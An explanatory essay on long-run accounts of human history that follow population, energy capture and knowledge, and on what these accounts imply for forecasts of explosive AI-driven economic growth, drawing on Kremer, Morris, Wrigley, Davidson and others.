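# Population, energy and knowledge as drivers of human history, and what they imply about advanced AI

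## What are civilisational-scale accounts of history, and why do AI forecasters use them?

Civilisational-scale accounts of history are attempts to explain how human societies changed over thousands of years by following a few quantities that can be counted or estimated, such as population, energy captured or goods produced. Each account proposes a cause for the changes in its chosen quantities. A conventional history of the Industrial Revolution covers British coal, wages, patents and politics, while a civilisational-scale account leaves out individual people and treats the event as a change in a long-run trend that starts with the first farmers.

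People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence turned to this literature to judge whether AI could plausibly make the world economy grow much faster than it does now. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) checked estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Cotra had put the chance of "transformative AI" at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, defining it as AI that makes gross world product grow by some 20–30% a year. Gross world product is the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, adjusted for prices, and it was then growing at roughly 3%. If economics gave strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, Cotra's estimates would be far too high. Davidson found that the answer depends heavily on how far back one looks. Output per person in the richest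 economies has grown by a steady 2% or so a year for more than a century, but the growth of world output has sped up over the last ten thousand years.

### The record

These accounts usually start with a count of people. The table's population figures up to 2000 come from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* by the economist De Long (1998), who took them from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer compiled them from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, from the ecologist Edward Deevey and from the United Nations. The last row comes from *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), a report on the UN projections in the Austrian newspaper Kurier. The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from the population figures.

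| Year | People (millions) | Average growth per year since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | – | – |
| 1 | 170 | 0.04% | about 1,850 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.06% | about 1,130 years |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.2% | about 330 years |
| 1950 | 2,500 | 0.6% | about 110 years |
| 2000 | 6,300 | 1.8% | about 38 years |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 1.1% | about 64 years |

Over twelve thousand years, the time it took the world's population to double shrank from nearly 2,000 years to less than a working life, but it has since lengthened. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, which implies average growth of under 0.4% a year until then.

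De Long noted that nearly all long-run population estimates lie close together, apart from one that puts the population around 5000 BC some eight times higher, but he added that this does not make them correct. One reason they agree is that they share sources, notably McEvedy and Jones, who wrote of their own methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." According to the research notes in What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose series many economists use, filled gaps with McEvedy and Jones's figures and drew heavily on them for everything before 1500.

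Still, the broad pattern holds even if the population estimates contain large errors. If 8 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, rather than 4 million, the population doubled about nine and a half times by 2000 instead of ten and a half, and its growth still accelerated. These errors matter much more for finer questions, such as whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps.

Estimates of gross world product before modern statistics are even less reliable. De Long multiplied population by income per person, using Maddison's income figures for the years since 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population had grown faster when incomes were higher, so he inferred earlier incomes from population growth. His preferred series rises from about $0.4 billion in 10,000 BC to $41 trillion in 2000, in 1990 dollars. It includes a fourfold allowance, which he called somewhat arbitrary, for kinds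 of goods that did not exist in 1800. Without that allowance, the figure for 10,000 BC is $1.4 billion. Because the early part of the series is derived largely from population data, it cannot serve as independent evidence for a theory that links population and output.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same as it gets larger, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. It grows hyperbolically when its percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

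Suppose a population takes 100 years to double, then 50 years to double again, then 25, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 200, so infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. The formula is size = 200 ÷ (200 − years elapsed). The table compares this growth with that of a population that doubles every 100 years.

| Years elapsed | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: growth rate per year |
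|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 | 2% |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 | 4% |
| 199 | 4.0 | 200 | 100% |
| 200 | 4 | no finite value | – |

For the first century, an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. The hyperbolic formula gives infinity at a date called a finite-time singularity, which here is year 200. The formula must have stopped describing anything real by then.

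Exponential growth of a quantity A follows dA/dt = kA, so the amount added per year is proportional to A. The general form is dA/dt = kAʳ, and any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. The example has r = 2. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, r for the historical economy looks more like 1.5 to 1.75, which is still well above 1. On a chart whose vertical axis rises by multiples (1, 10, 100), exponential growth makes a straight line, but world population from year 0 to 1970, as plotted in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, bends clearly upward.

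Growth can speed up without being hyperbolic, though. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A log A, in which doublings keep coming faster but A stays finite at every date. He also shows that a feedback loop cannot produce a singularity if each cycle takes some minimum time, however much each cycle adds. A loop that depends on people having and raising children has such a minimum. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The open question is how long growth follows the curve before something stops it.

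### Energy, people and ideas

Three candidates for the driving cause recur in these accounts: energy capture, population and knowledge. Energy capture is all the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel, animal power and raw materials, usually measured per person per day. A society that captures more energy can feed more people, get more work out of each of them, and free some from farming to study and teach. A larger population has more people to clear land and dig coal, and more who might have a useful idea. Knowledge lets people get more food and power from the same land and fuel, which supports a larger population, and some inventions, such as the printing press, also help other ideas spread. Each of the three can therefore increase the other two. Authors disagree about which one determines the pace of change, and growth economists have often left energy out altogether.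 In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) acknowledges this omission in his own equations, then adds natural resources to them.

Two further ideas do most of the work in the economic versions.

One such account comes from Thomas Malthus. If farmers in a valley learn to get a tenth more grain from the same fields, everybody eats better at first. But more children survive, and after some generations the valley has more people and income per person is back where it started. Economists call this a Malthusian regime, in which extra output raises the population but not, in the long run, income per person. Roodman thinks most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. If so, population is also a rough measure of technology, because technology determined how many people the land could support.

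The other is the nonrival idea. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but every farmer can use its design at once, and the design doesn't wear out. An invention therefore costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Roodman illustrates the consequence with simple arithmetic. Doubling the workers, machines and skills in an economy doubles output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Doubling the stock of technology as well, so that every worker and machine yields twice as much, quadruples output. The extra output pays for more workers, machines, skills and technology, so the next increase in output is larger.

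Together, the two offer an explanation for the acceleration. Kremer turned it into a model in which population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the example of the shrinking doublings. The loop only works while richer societies have more children. Around 1880, by Davidson's dating, the demographic transition (the shift from high to low death and birth rates) reversed that pattern in the leading economies, and families got smaller as incomes rose.

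### Extending the curve or changing the mechanism

Forecasters put this material to two quite different uses, and it is easy to run them together.

Some forecasters extrapolate the long-run curve of economic growth. Davidson observes that annual world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continues, growth will reach 30%, his threshold for "explosive growth", within a few decades. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the extrapolation with formal statistics and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output, which he reads as a sign of instability rather than a literal prediction. This approach appeals to forecasters because it doesn't require them to understand AI. It takes an outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases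 rather than the details of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who neglect such records predict worse.

Other forecasters keep the historical mechanism but substitute AI systems for people. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Since the demographic transition, more output has no longer led to more people. But if AI systems can substitute very effectively for human workers, in research as well as production, more output can buy more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. Davidson argues that if the old loop produced accelerating growth, acceleration should be the default expectation for the new one.

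World growth has fallen far behind its long-run trend since the middle of the twentieth century, as AI Impacts points out. This counts directly against extending the curve, but it is what the argument from mechanism would lead us to expect once the loop broke. Growth statistics can then do little to confirm that argument either. It depends on whether machines can replace inventors, and on whether some other shortage would then limit growth. The mechanism also doesn't give a date. Extending the curve does, but the curve is drawn mostly from centuries in which more output meant more people, so it can't be used to tell when a machine capable of restarting the loop will arrive.

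### The ordinary expectation

Most economists who look ahead to 2100 expect growth of a few percent a year, rather than 30% or infinite output. Roodman sets out the usual reasoning. Even in the UN's high projection of 2019, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by the end of the century. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries that grow much faster, as Japan once did, are catching up with the leaders and slow down as they get close. Together, these trends suggest that world growth should settle at about 2.5% a year or less. In the survey of experts that Davidson relies on, the average forecast for growth in output per person was 2.1% a year, and every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that the average to 2100 would stay below 5%. Davidson notes that the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century data and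 did not mention AI, and that the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten.

Official projections are similar. According to Business Recorder's *OECD sees long-term growth prospects almost halving in major economies*, the OECD expects trend growth across its members and the G20 countries to fall from 3% before the pandemic to 1.7% by 2060, as workforces age and emerging economies find further gains harder to achieve. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October figures for world growth as 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The Fund's economists include AI's effect in these figures, and say an AI boom is offsetting the damage from more expensive oil and gas.

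If the world economy grows 2.5% a year, it doubles in 28 years and is about six times its present size in 2100. At 30% a year, it doubles in under three years and reaches that size in seven.

The same theory can produce both the slow forecast and the fast one. If progress depends on the number of researchers, and each new idea is harder to find than the last, then growth in income per person will eventually slow if world population levels off. Davidson considers that kind of stagnation highly plausible. In his explosive-growth scenario, progress still depends on the number of researchers, but AI systems serve as the researchers.

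## How far does energy capture explain the growth of civilisations?

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts to quantify the acceleration of history in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He relied almost entirely on energy, and chose coal as his gauge because, he said, nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress by coal output. He roughly estimated that the power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

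That estimate reflects both more coal mined and more efficient engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase in power, so the tonnage must have grown 16- to 21-fold, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years. Adams checked his ratio against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

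Adams had no figures for the years before 1820. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and extended it back to 1400 "to save trouble". This was a fair guess. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* puts the growth of English coal use between 1560 and 1800 at about 1.7% a year, or a doubling every 41 years. But for the decades he could measure, Adams found a constant doubling time, which is ordinary exponential growth, so the acceleration in his law comes from the centuries he guessed at.

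Adams forecast that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power", and that bombs would double in force and number every ten years. The human mind had coped with new forces so far, he wrote, "but it would need to jump". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, he also feared that Atlantic civilisation would fall, as he thought Rome had, by using too much energy too quickly.

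As Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable*, Adams wrote five years later, in 1909, of progress becoming "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025, which makes him a forerunner of the people who now expect AI to bring a technological singularity. To reach his dates, he gave the age of mechanical power the 300 years from 1600 to 1900, the electrical age after it the square root of 300, about 17 years, and the next age the square root of 17, about 4 years. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical age is extended to 2000. The method only works if one counts in years. The same 300 years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which would make the electrical age 5 years long instead of 17.

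Ten more doublings would have multiplied the world's power by 1,024 during the twentieth century. Fossil fuel use grew about fifteenfold, and a fourfold gain in efficiency would raise that to only about sixtyfold. It is uncertain how literally Adams meant any of this. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread his borrowings from physics, partly because they missed his love of paradox.

### White's formula

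Leslie White, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, turned the link between energy and progress into a general law. Culture develops, he argued in 1943, as people harness more energy per head each year, or as they improve the tools that put it to work. *Culture and Energy Usage*, an encyclopedia article, credits him with the first fully developed energy theory of cultural evolution in the social sciences. The usual form of his law is:

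C = E × T

In White's formula, E is the energy a society harnesses per person per year, T is the efficiency of the tools that use it, and C is the society's degree of cultural development. Because the formula multiplies E by T, doubling the energy supply has the same effect as doubling the tools' efficiency. But White considered energy more basic, because there is a limit to how efficient a tool can become, while people can keep finding more energy. The idea spread well beyond anthropology. *Xenology*, a study of what alien civilisations might be like, called White's theory one of the best efforts so far to treat civilisation systematically, and the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked imaginary civilisations by how much power they use.

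Of the three terms in White's law, only energy (E) has a unit. If a village replaces its stone axes with steel ones and cuts twice as much firewood for each meal the woodcutters eat, the efficiency of its technology (T) has doubled for woodcutting, but White gives no way to average that with the village's pottery, irrigation and grain stores. Cultural development (C) is even harder to measure. If C just means E multiplied by T, the law is true by definition and explains nothing. If it means something separate, such as literacy or the size of cities, somebody has to decide how much each of those counts.

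The sociologist Max Weber had already found a related difficulty in 1909, in an attack on the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald that Mikkelsen and Schwartz translated as *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984). Factory owners prefer power looms to hand weavers even when the looms use more energy per yard of cloth, because they save expensive labour, so energy efficiency alone can't explain the choice.

### Estimating what people captured

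Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, avoided the trouble with T and C by estimating only E. Energy capture is one of four measures in his index of social development, and Morris (2013) called it "the bottom line" in a talk on his book *The Measure of Civilization*. His figures include the materials in houses, clothes and tools as well as food and fuel, and cover only the most developed area in the West at each date. The table gives a selection from *Social Development* (Morris 2010).

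| Date | Leading area | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BC | Foragers in southwest Asia | 4,000 |
| 5000 BC | Farmers in southwest Asia | 8,000 |
| AD 100 | Roman Italy | 31,000 |
| 700 | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 |
| 1700 | Northwest Europe | 32,000 |
| 1800 | Britain | 38,000 |
| 1900 | Northwest Europe and northeast United States | 92,000 |
| 2000 | United States | 230,000 |

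The first figure is among the most reliable of those before 1700. An adult needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to stay healthy, and Morris allows the foragers another 2,000 for firewood, clothing, tools and huts. They could not have left the remains that archaeologists find if they had used much less than this total, and they would have left richer remains if they had used much more.

The Roman figure is harder to estimate. Historians who estimate Roman incomes usually start with the food a person needs and add at most 75% for everything else. Converted into energy, their results run from about 4,400 kilocalories per person per day across the empire to 12,700 for Italy. Morris thinks the addition should be about 400%. Farmers in cool climates have often burned up to 2.5 tons of wood and other plant matter per person per year, which he converts into some 12,000 to 22,000 kilocalories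 a day. Romans also had big houses with good drains, and threw away so many pots that one dump outside Rome holds the remains of 25 million. He therefore puts non-food energy in Roman Italy at about 25,000 kilocalories a day, which leaves some 6,000 for food and animal feed.

The energy historian Vaclav Smil's estimate is far lower. He judged that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did, which implies that Romans used only 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories per person a day. Morris replies that this would put Rome level with some of the simplest farming societies on record. He adds that it conflicts with the lead pollution Roman industry left in bogs and ice, and with Smil's own figures for fuel use in eighteenth-century Europe. Morris's case is stronger, but his 400% is still a judgement, not a measurement. Energy capture rose nearly eightfold between the Ice Age and the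 Roman Empire on his figures, but may not have doubled on Smil's.

Morris's early figures are also weaker evidence because he infers much of the energy from houses, pots and monuments, which are themselves signs of development. Energy and development therefore rise together on a graph of antiquity partly because both are estimated from the same remains. De Long's early output figures have a similar problem, since they partly repeat his population figures.

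The series does correct the common view that living standards stood still under the Malthusian regime. Food per person barely rose for thousands of years, but Morris argues that non-food energy per person, in goods such as bricks and firewood, accumulated slowly. He uses this to reject the economist Gregory Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than one in 100,000 BC.

### Coal and the limits of land

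From Roman times to the eighteenth century, energy capture in Morris's table stays close to 30,000 kilocalories. The historian E. A. Wrigley explained why it might have stayed there. He called the world before fossil fuels an "organic economy", meaning one that gets nearly everything from plants. Campop (2024), the Cambridge population history group that Wrigley co-founded, describes how sunlight grew the plants, which fed people and animals and supplied wood for heat and fibre for cloth. Even iron depended on plants, because smelters burned charcoal to extract metal from ore.

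All of these uses compete for the same land. If landowners turn fields into sheep pasture, the country has more wool but less grain. If ironmasters want more charcoal, somebody has to grow trees on land that could have been used for crops or animals. Population growth makes the competition worse, because more people need more food, fuel and clothing, and farmers must work poorer soil to provide them. Better farming can only postpone this pressure on land, because each acre receives a fixed amount of sunlight and plants store only a tiny part of it.

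Coal also comes from photosynthesis, but in forests that grew hundreds of millions of years ago. A mine takes up very little land and supplies heat that would otherwise require a large wood. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls coal an "escape route" from the organic economy, but one that brought new dangers. One danger is that burning coal depletes a finite stock, whereas a well-managed wood grows back.

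Energy Skeptic's *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations*, which appears to draw on Wrigley, estimates that a million tons of coal gives as much heat as the yearly growth of 2 million acres of woodland. Wood gives roughly half as much heat as coal, so this implies that an acre grows about a ton of dry wood a year. British mines produced about 15 million tons of coal in 1800, and replacing it would have taken 30 million acres of woodland, or just over half of Great Britain. By the early 1850s output was around 60 million tons, and the woodland needed would have covered Great Britain twice. Even if an acre yielded twice as much wood, replacing the 1850s output would have taken an area the size of the whole island.

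In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley also estimated an upper limit for the organic economy. The sunlight that falls on England and Wales in a year carries as much energy as about 16 billion tons of coal. If plants capture 0.35% of it, they store the equivalent of 56 million tons. That total includes every crop, weed and hedge, so the real limit was far lower. Britain's annual coal output passed 56 million tons around the middle of the nineteenth century.

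These tonnages show that Morris's figures understate coal's share of British energy use in 1800. Fifteen million tons of coal, divided among Great Britain's 10.5 million people, comes to about 27,000 kilocalories per person per day. Morris allots only 7,000 to fossil fuel at that date and 25,000 to wood and other non-food plant matter. His total of 38,000 may be about right, but for Britain he has the shares of fossil fuel and plant matter nearly reversed. According to Soft Machines, coal use overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, so the country was well on its way out of the organic economy long before it had factories.

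### Cause or condition?

That early date makes it harder to argue that coal set off the Industrial Revolution. The English first used coal for heat, to warm houses and boil salt, and burned more and more of it for over a century before the age of steam-driven factories. In a column for VoxEU, Wrigley made the narrower claim that escaping the limits of the organic economy required access to energy from outside the yearly growth of plants. He called this access a *sine qua non* but did not say that coal was enough.

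The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey dispute that coal was the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. Coal had lain under England throughout human history, and Chinese ironworkers burned it on a large scale in the eleventh century without starting an industrial revolution. Mokyr credits the growth of useful knowledge and changes in how it spread, while McCloskey puts more weight on a new respect for commerce and invention. The supply of coal also depended on know-how. By the 1740s, miners in northeast England had largely worked out the shallow seams and had to learn to drain and ventilate their pits to reach deeper coal. Mokyr also doubts that early industry needed coal as much as Wrigley supposed, since many of the first cotton mills ran on water power.

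Judging by the woodland needed to replace coal, Britain in 1800 could conceivably have managed with less of it by using more water power and importing timber and iron. By the 1850s, no combination of these looks remotely sufficient. The case that coal sustained industrial growth is therefore much stronger than the case that it started it.

Energy capture is sometimes an effect of a society's fortunes rather than their cause. In Morris's leading area, it fell by about a fifth between AD 200 and 700. He traces the start of the decline to an epidemic in the 160s, and the worst of it to political and economic collapse from the fifth century onward. Among modern countries, differences in energy use also don't closely match differences in income or life expectancy. By Morris's figures, Japan captured 104,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, less than half the American amount, yet Japanese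 incomes were about three-quarters of American ones and Japanese people lived about four years longer.

Smil argues that energy limits what a society can do but doesn't determine what it will do, and that great art doesn't follow fuel consumption at all. The Soviet Union, for example, was the world's largest oil producer shortly before it fell apart. Smil's caution is useful here because he takes energy so seriously. Eliason's highlights from *Energy and Civilization* include his remark that energy is "the only universal currency", and in the chapter *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* (2017) he stresses how completely modern life depends on ancient stores of energy.

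Fuel does nothing for an economy until it is converted into motion, light or heat where people want it. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres and his colleague Benjamin Warr called this useful work, and thought that critics often looked at raw energy instead. An early steam engine turned about 1% of the energy in its coal into motion, while a modern coal-fired power station turns around 40% into electricity. A ton of coal therefore delivers about forty times as much useful work as it did then, although it counts as the same amount in raw energy statistics.

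Ayres and Warr began with exergy, the part of energy that can in principle do work. Ayres (2021) measured it for the United States from 1900 to 2004, in crops, metals and chemicals as well as fuels. Multiplying exergy by the efficiency of the machines that use it gives useful work. When Ayres and Warr added useful work to capital and labour in a model of the American economy, the model followed output closely from 1900 to the mid-1970s. This matters because the standard method leaves a large share of growth unexplained, under the label of technical progress. Robert Solow, who introduced that method in 1957, put the unexplained share of growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 at seven-eighths. After the mid-1970s, output began to grow faster than useful work.

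Most economists remain unpersuaded. Energy accounts for well under a tenth of costs in rich economies, and the usual theory takes an input's share of costs as a guide to how much it adds to output. Ayres and Warr reply that a cheap input can still be indispensable, as electricity is during a power cut. The close fit between useful work and output also doesn't establish which came first, since a growing economy buys more machines and runs them harder. And useful work is, in effect, White's E × T with a proper unit for T. It rises both when miners open a new seam and when an engineer designs a better engine, so the efficiency figures still contain much of the technical progress that Ayres and Warr seemed to have explained by energy.

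## How does a larger population produce faster technological change?

Energy statistics can show the effect of a better steam engine, but not why someone built it. Economists who study growth over thousands of years have mostly looked to population size for the explanation. They draw on three earlier writers, who disagreed about whether population growth causes technological change or results from it.

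Thomas Malthus argued in his 1798 essay that population follows technology, so better harvests lead to more people. He had no theory of why farming improves.

In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth leads farmers to change their methods, rather than the reverse. Frank Elwell sets out her sequence in *Ester Boserup on the Evolution of Agriculture*. Where land is plentiful, farmers burn a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and then leave it for 20 to 25 years while the trees grow back. The ash fertilises the soil and the fire clears the weeds, so farmers don't need hoes. As the population grows, they return to each patch after six to ten years. By then only bushes and small trees have grown back, burning no longer clears the ground properly, and farmers need hoes. If they return after only a year or two, they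 find grass, which is hard to remove with a hoe, so they need ploughs. Each step produces more food per acre but less per hour of work. Boserup's theory explains why farmers adopt the plough better than it explains how the plough was invented.

The economist Simon Kuznets (1960) argued in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* that a larger population has more inventors. If 0.05% of any population are geniuses, a country of a million people has 500 of them and a country of a billion has 500,000, and anyone anywhere can use what they discover. Kuznets expected the larger group to produce more per head as well, since a discovery in chemistry helps physicists too, and creative people do better with others like them nearby. But the additional people must get as much schooling and equipment as everyone else, or the population will have a larger share of "mute Miltons and unfulfilled Newtons".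 He admitted that the argument was venturesome.

### Kremer's model

Kremer combined Malthus's limit on population with Kuznets's idea that a larger population has more inventors. He left out Boserup's mechanism, in which hardship drives people to invent, although Ronald Lee had used it in a similar model in 1988. Under that mechanism, rising incomes should have slowed invention, but Kremer thinks incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history.

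His model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A pᵃ T¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, so each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. If a is two-thirds, doubling the number of farmers raises the harvest by only 59%, so each person has about a fifth less. Since the amount of land doesn't change, Kremer sets T to 1, which makes income per person A ÷ p¹⁻ᵃ.

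Now suppose that population grows whenever income per person is above some level s, and shrinks whenever it is below. This is Malthus's assumption, and s is often called subsistence, though it may be higher than the bare minimum for survival. If population adjusts quickly, income stays at s, and therefore:

p¹⁻ᵃ = A/s

If a is two-thirds, doubling A can support eight times as many people at the same income per person. Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this case.

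The remaining assumption comes from Kuznets. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and an invention improves technology by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. If g is research productivity per person, the growth rate of technology is:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as that, so:

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−a)] × p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. To find the path over time, write k for g/(1−a), which gives dp/dt = kp². Dividing both sides by p² shows that 1/p falls by the same amount, k, every year. Because T is 1, 1/p is simply the land available per person. If population starts at p₀, then after t years land per person is 1/p₀ − kt, and population is:

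p(t) = 1 ÷ (1/p₀ − kt)

This is a hyperbola. Land per person reaches zero and population becomes infinite after 1/(kp₀) years. In the earlier example of shrinking doublings, p₀ is 1 and k is 1/200.

Kremer didn't expect population to become infinite, which a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had predicted for 13 November 2026. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise slowly and eventually bring on the demographic transition. He also tried a weaker assumption about research, that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology. The population growth rate is then proportional to pᵃ, roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth still accelerates.

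The assumption that income stays at s is open to doubt. According to VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, studies of pre-industrial Europe find that higher wages sped up population growth too little to stop wages from rising as technology improved. This weak response matters over a wage earner's lifetime, but less in a model that covers a million years. If a 10% rise in income adds just 0.1 percentage points to annual population growth, and a is two-thirds, the additional people would still wipe out half of the rise in about two centuries.

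### A million years of population figures

If the model is right, the population growth rate should rise in proportion to population. If technology advances at a steady pace whatever the population, the growth rate should stay constant. Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with average growth during it. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

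The table compares actual growth in some of Kremer's periods with the growth that his slope implies.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 200–400 | 190 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750–1800 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
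| 1850–1875 | 1,200 | 0.40% | 0.63% |
| 1900–1920 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits the modern centuries fairly well but antiquity badly. Between 5000 and 4000 BC, population grew about thirteen times as fast as the slope implies. Errors like this barely reduce the 92% of variation that the line accounts for, because they are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, while growth rates in the twentieth century differ by a point or more. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope changed only slightly, to 0.504, but the line accounted for only 62% of the variation. Using three other series of population estimates, he found slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

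Technology might also accelerate without population growth, if each invention makes the next one easier. Kremer calculated that for this effect alone to match the historical record, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase nearly that much.

### Regions separated by the sea

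A single series for the whole world can't rule out that something else sped up along with population. Kremer therefore looked for populations that couldn't learn from one another. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island then had almost no contact until after 1492. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

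| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The four regions that were still inhabited can be ranked in 24 ways, so if size made no difference, the chance of this order was 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it was 1 in 120.

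Kremer also used the hyperbola to predict the densities. He started every region at 0.03 people per square kilometre and chose k so that the Old World reached its actual density in 1500. The formula then gave about 0.03 for both Australia and Tasmania, close to their actual densities, but 0.06 for the Americas, a sixth of the figure in the table. The fit also required a k more than six times as large as the one from the world population figures. Kremer attributed part of the discrepancy to differences in land and to a starting population that may be too low. The ranking of the regions supports his theory better than the numerical fit does.

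### China's missing industrial revolution

China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million, according to Kremer's appendix, but industrialization began in Britain, which had about ten million.

Kremer's main reply is that ideas spread between countries. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it is richer because it can use other countries' inventions. The population that matters in his model is everyone who can learn from one another, even after a long delay. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, that was roughly the whole Old World.

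He also considers that poor people may have less chance to invent. A crowded country might then produce fewer inventions than an emptier one, but only if inventiveness depends very strongly on income. In the example above, doubling the population cut income by a fifth. That loss would have to halve each person's chance of inventing something to cancel the benefit of having twice as many people. Even then, total invention would still grow over the centuries, because in the long run population rises when technology has made room for more people at the same income.

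These replies preserve Kremer's prediction for the world as a whole, but not any prediction about which country will industrialise or in which century. He attributes such differences to economic and political institutions. The replies also weaken his evidence, because Europe, India and China supply one case instead of three if they count as one population. *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change* (2004) adds density to the model alongside population size to try to explain regional differences better.

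### Rewards for inventors

In Kremer's simple model, a person is as likely to invent something in 10,000 BC as in 1900. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the Stanford economist Charles Jones dropped that assumption. He simulated the economy from 25,000 BC to the twentieth century and let the share of output that pays for invention change over time. In his model, that share is also the share of the workforce that looks for new ideas.

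In Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, a factor of 4 to earlier discoveries that made later ones easier, and a factor of 245 to better rewards for inventors. That is about seven doublings from population, two from earlier discoveries and eight from rewards. Population grew almost 500-fold between 25,000 BC and 1900, by Kremer's figures, but it contributes a smaller factor because Jones assumes that some inventors duplicate one another's work. Without the improvement in rewards that he estimates for the twentieth century, the simulated Industrial Revolution happens more than 300 years later.

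The factor of 245 comes from fitting a simulation to historical population figures, not from records of patents or prizes. Jones adjusted the inventors' share, along with temporary losses of productivity from wars and famines, until the simulated population matched those figures exactly. The factor can therefore include anything else that made people more inventive, such as schooling or the printing press.

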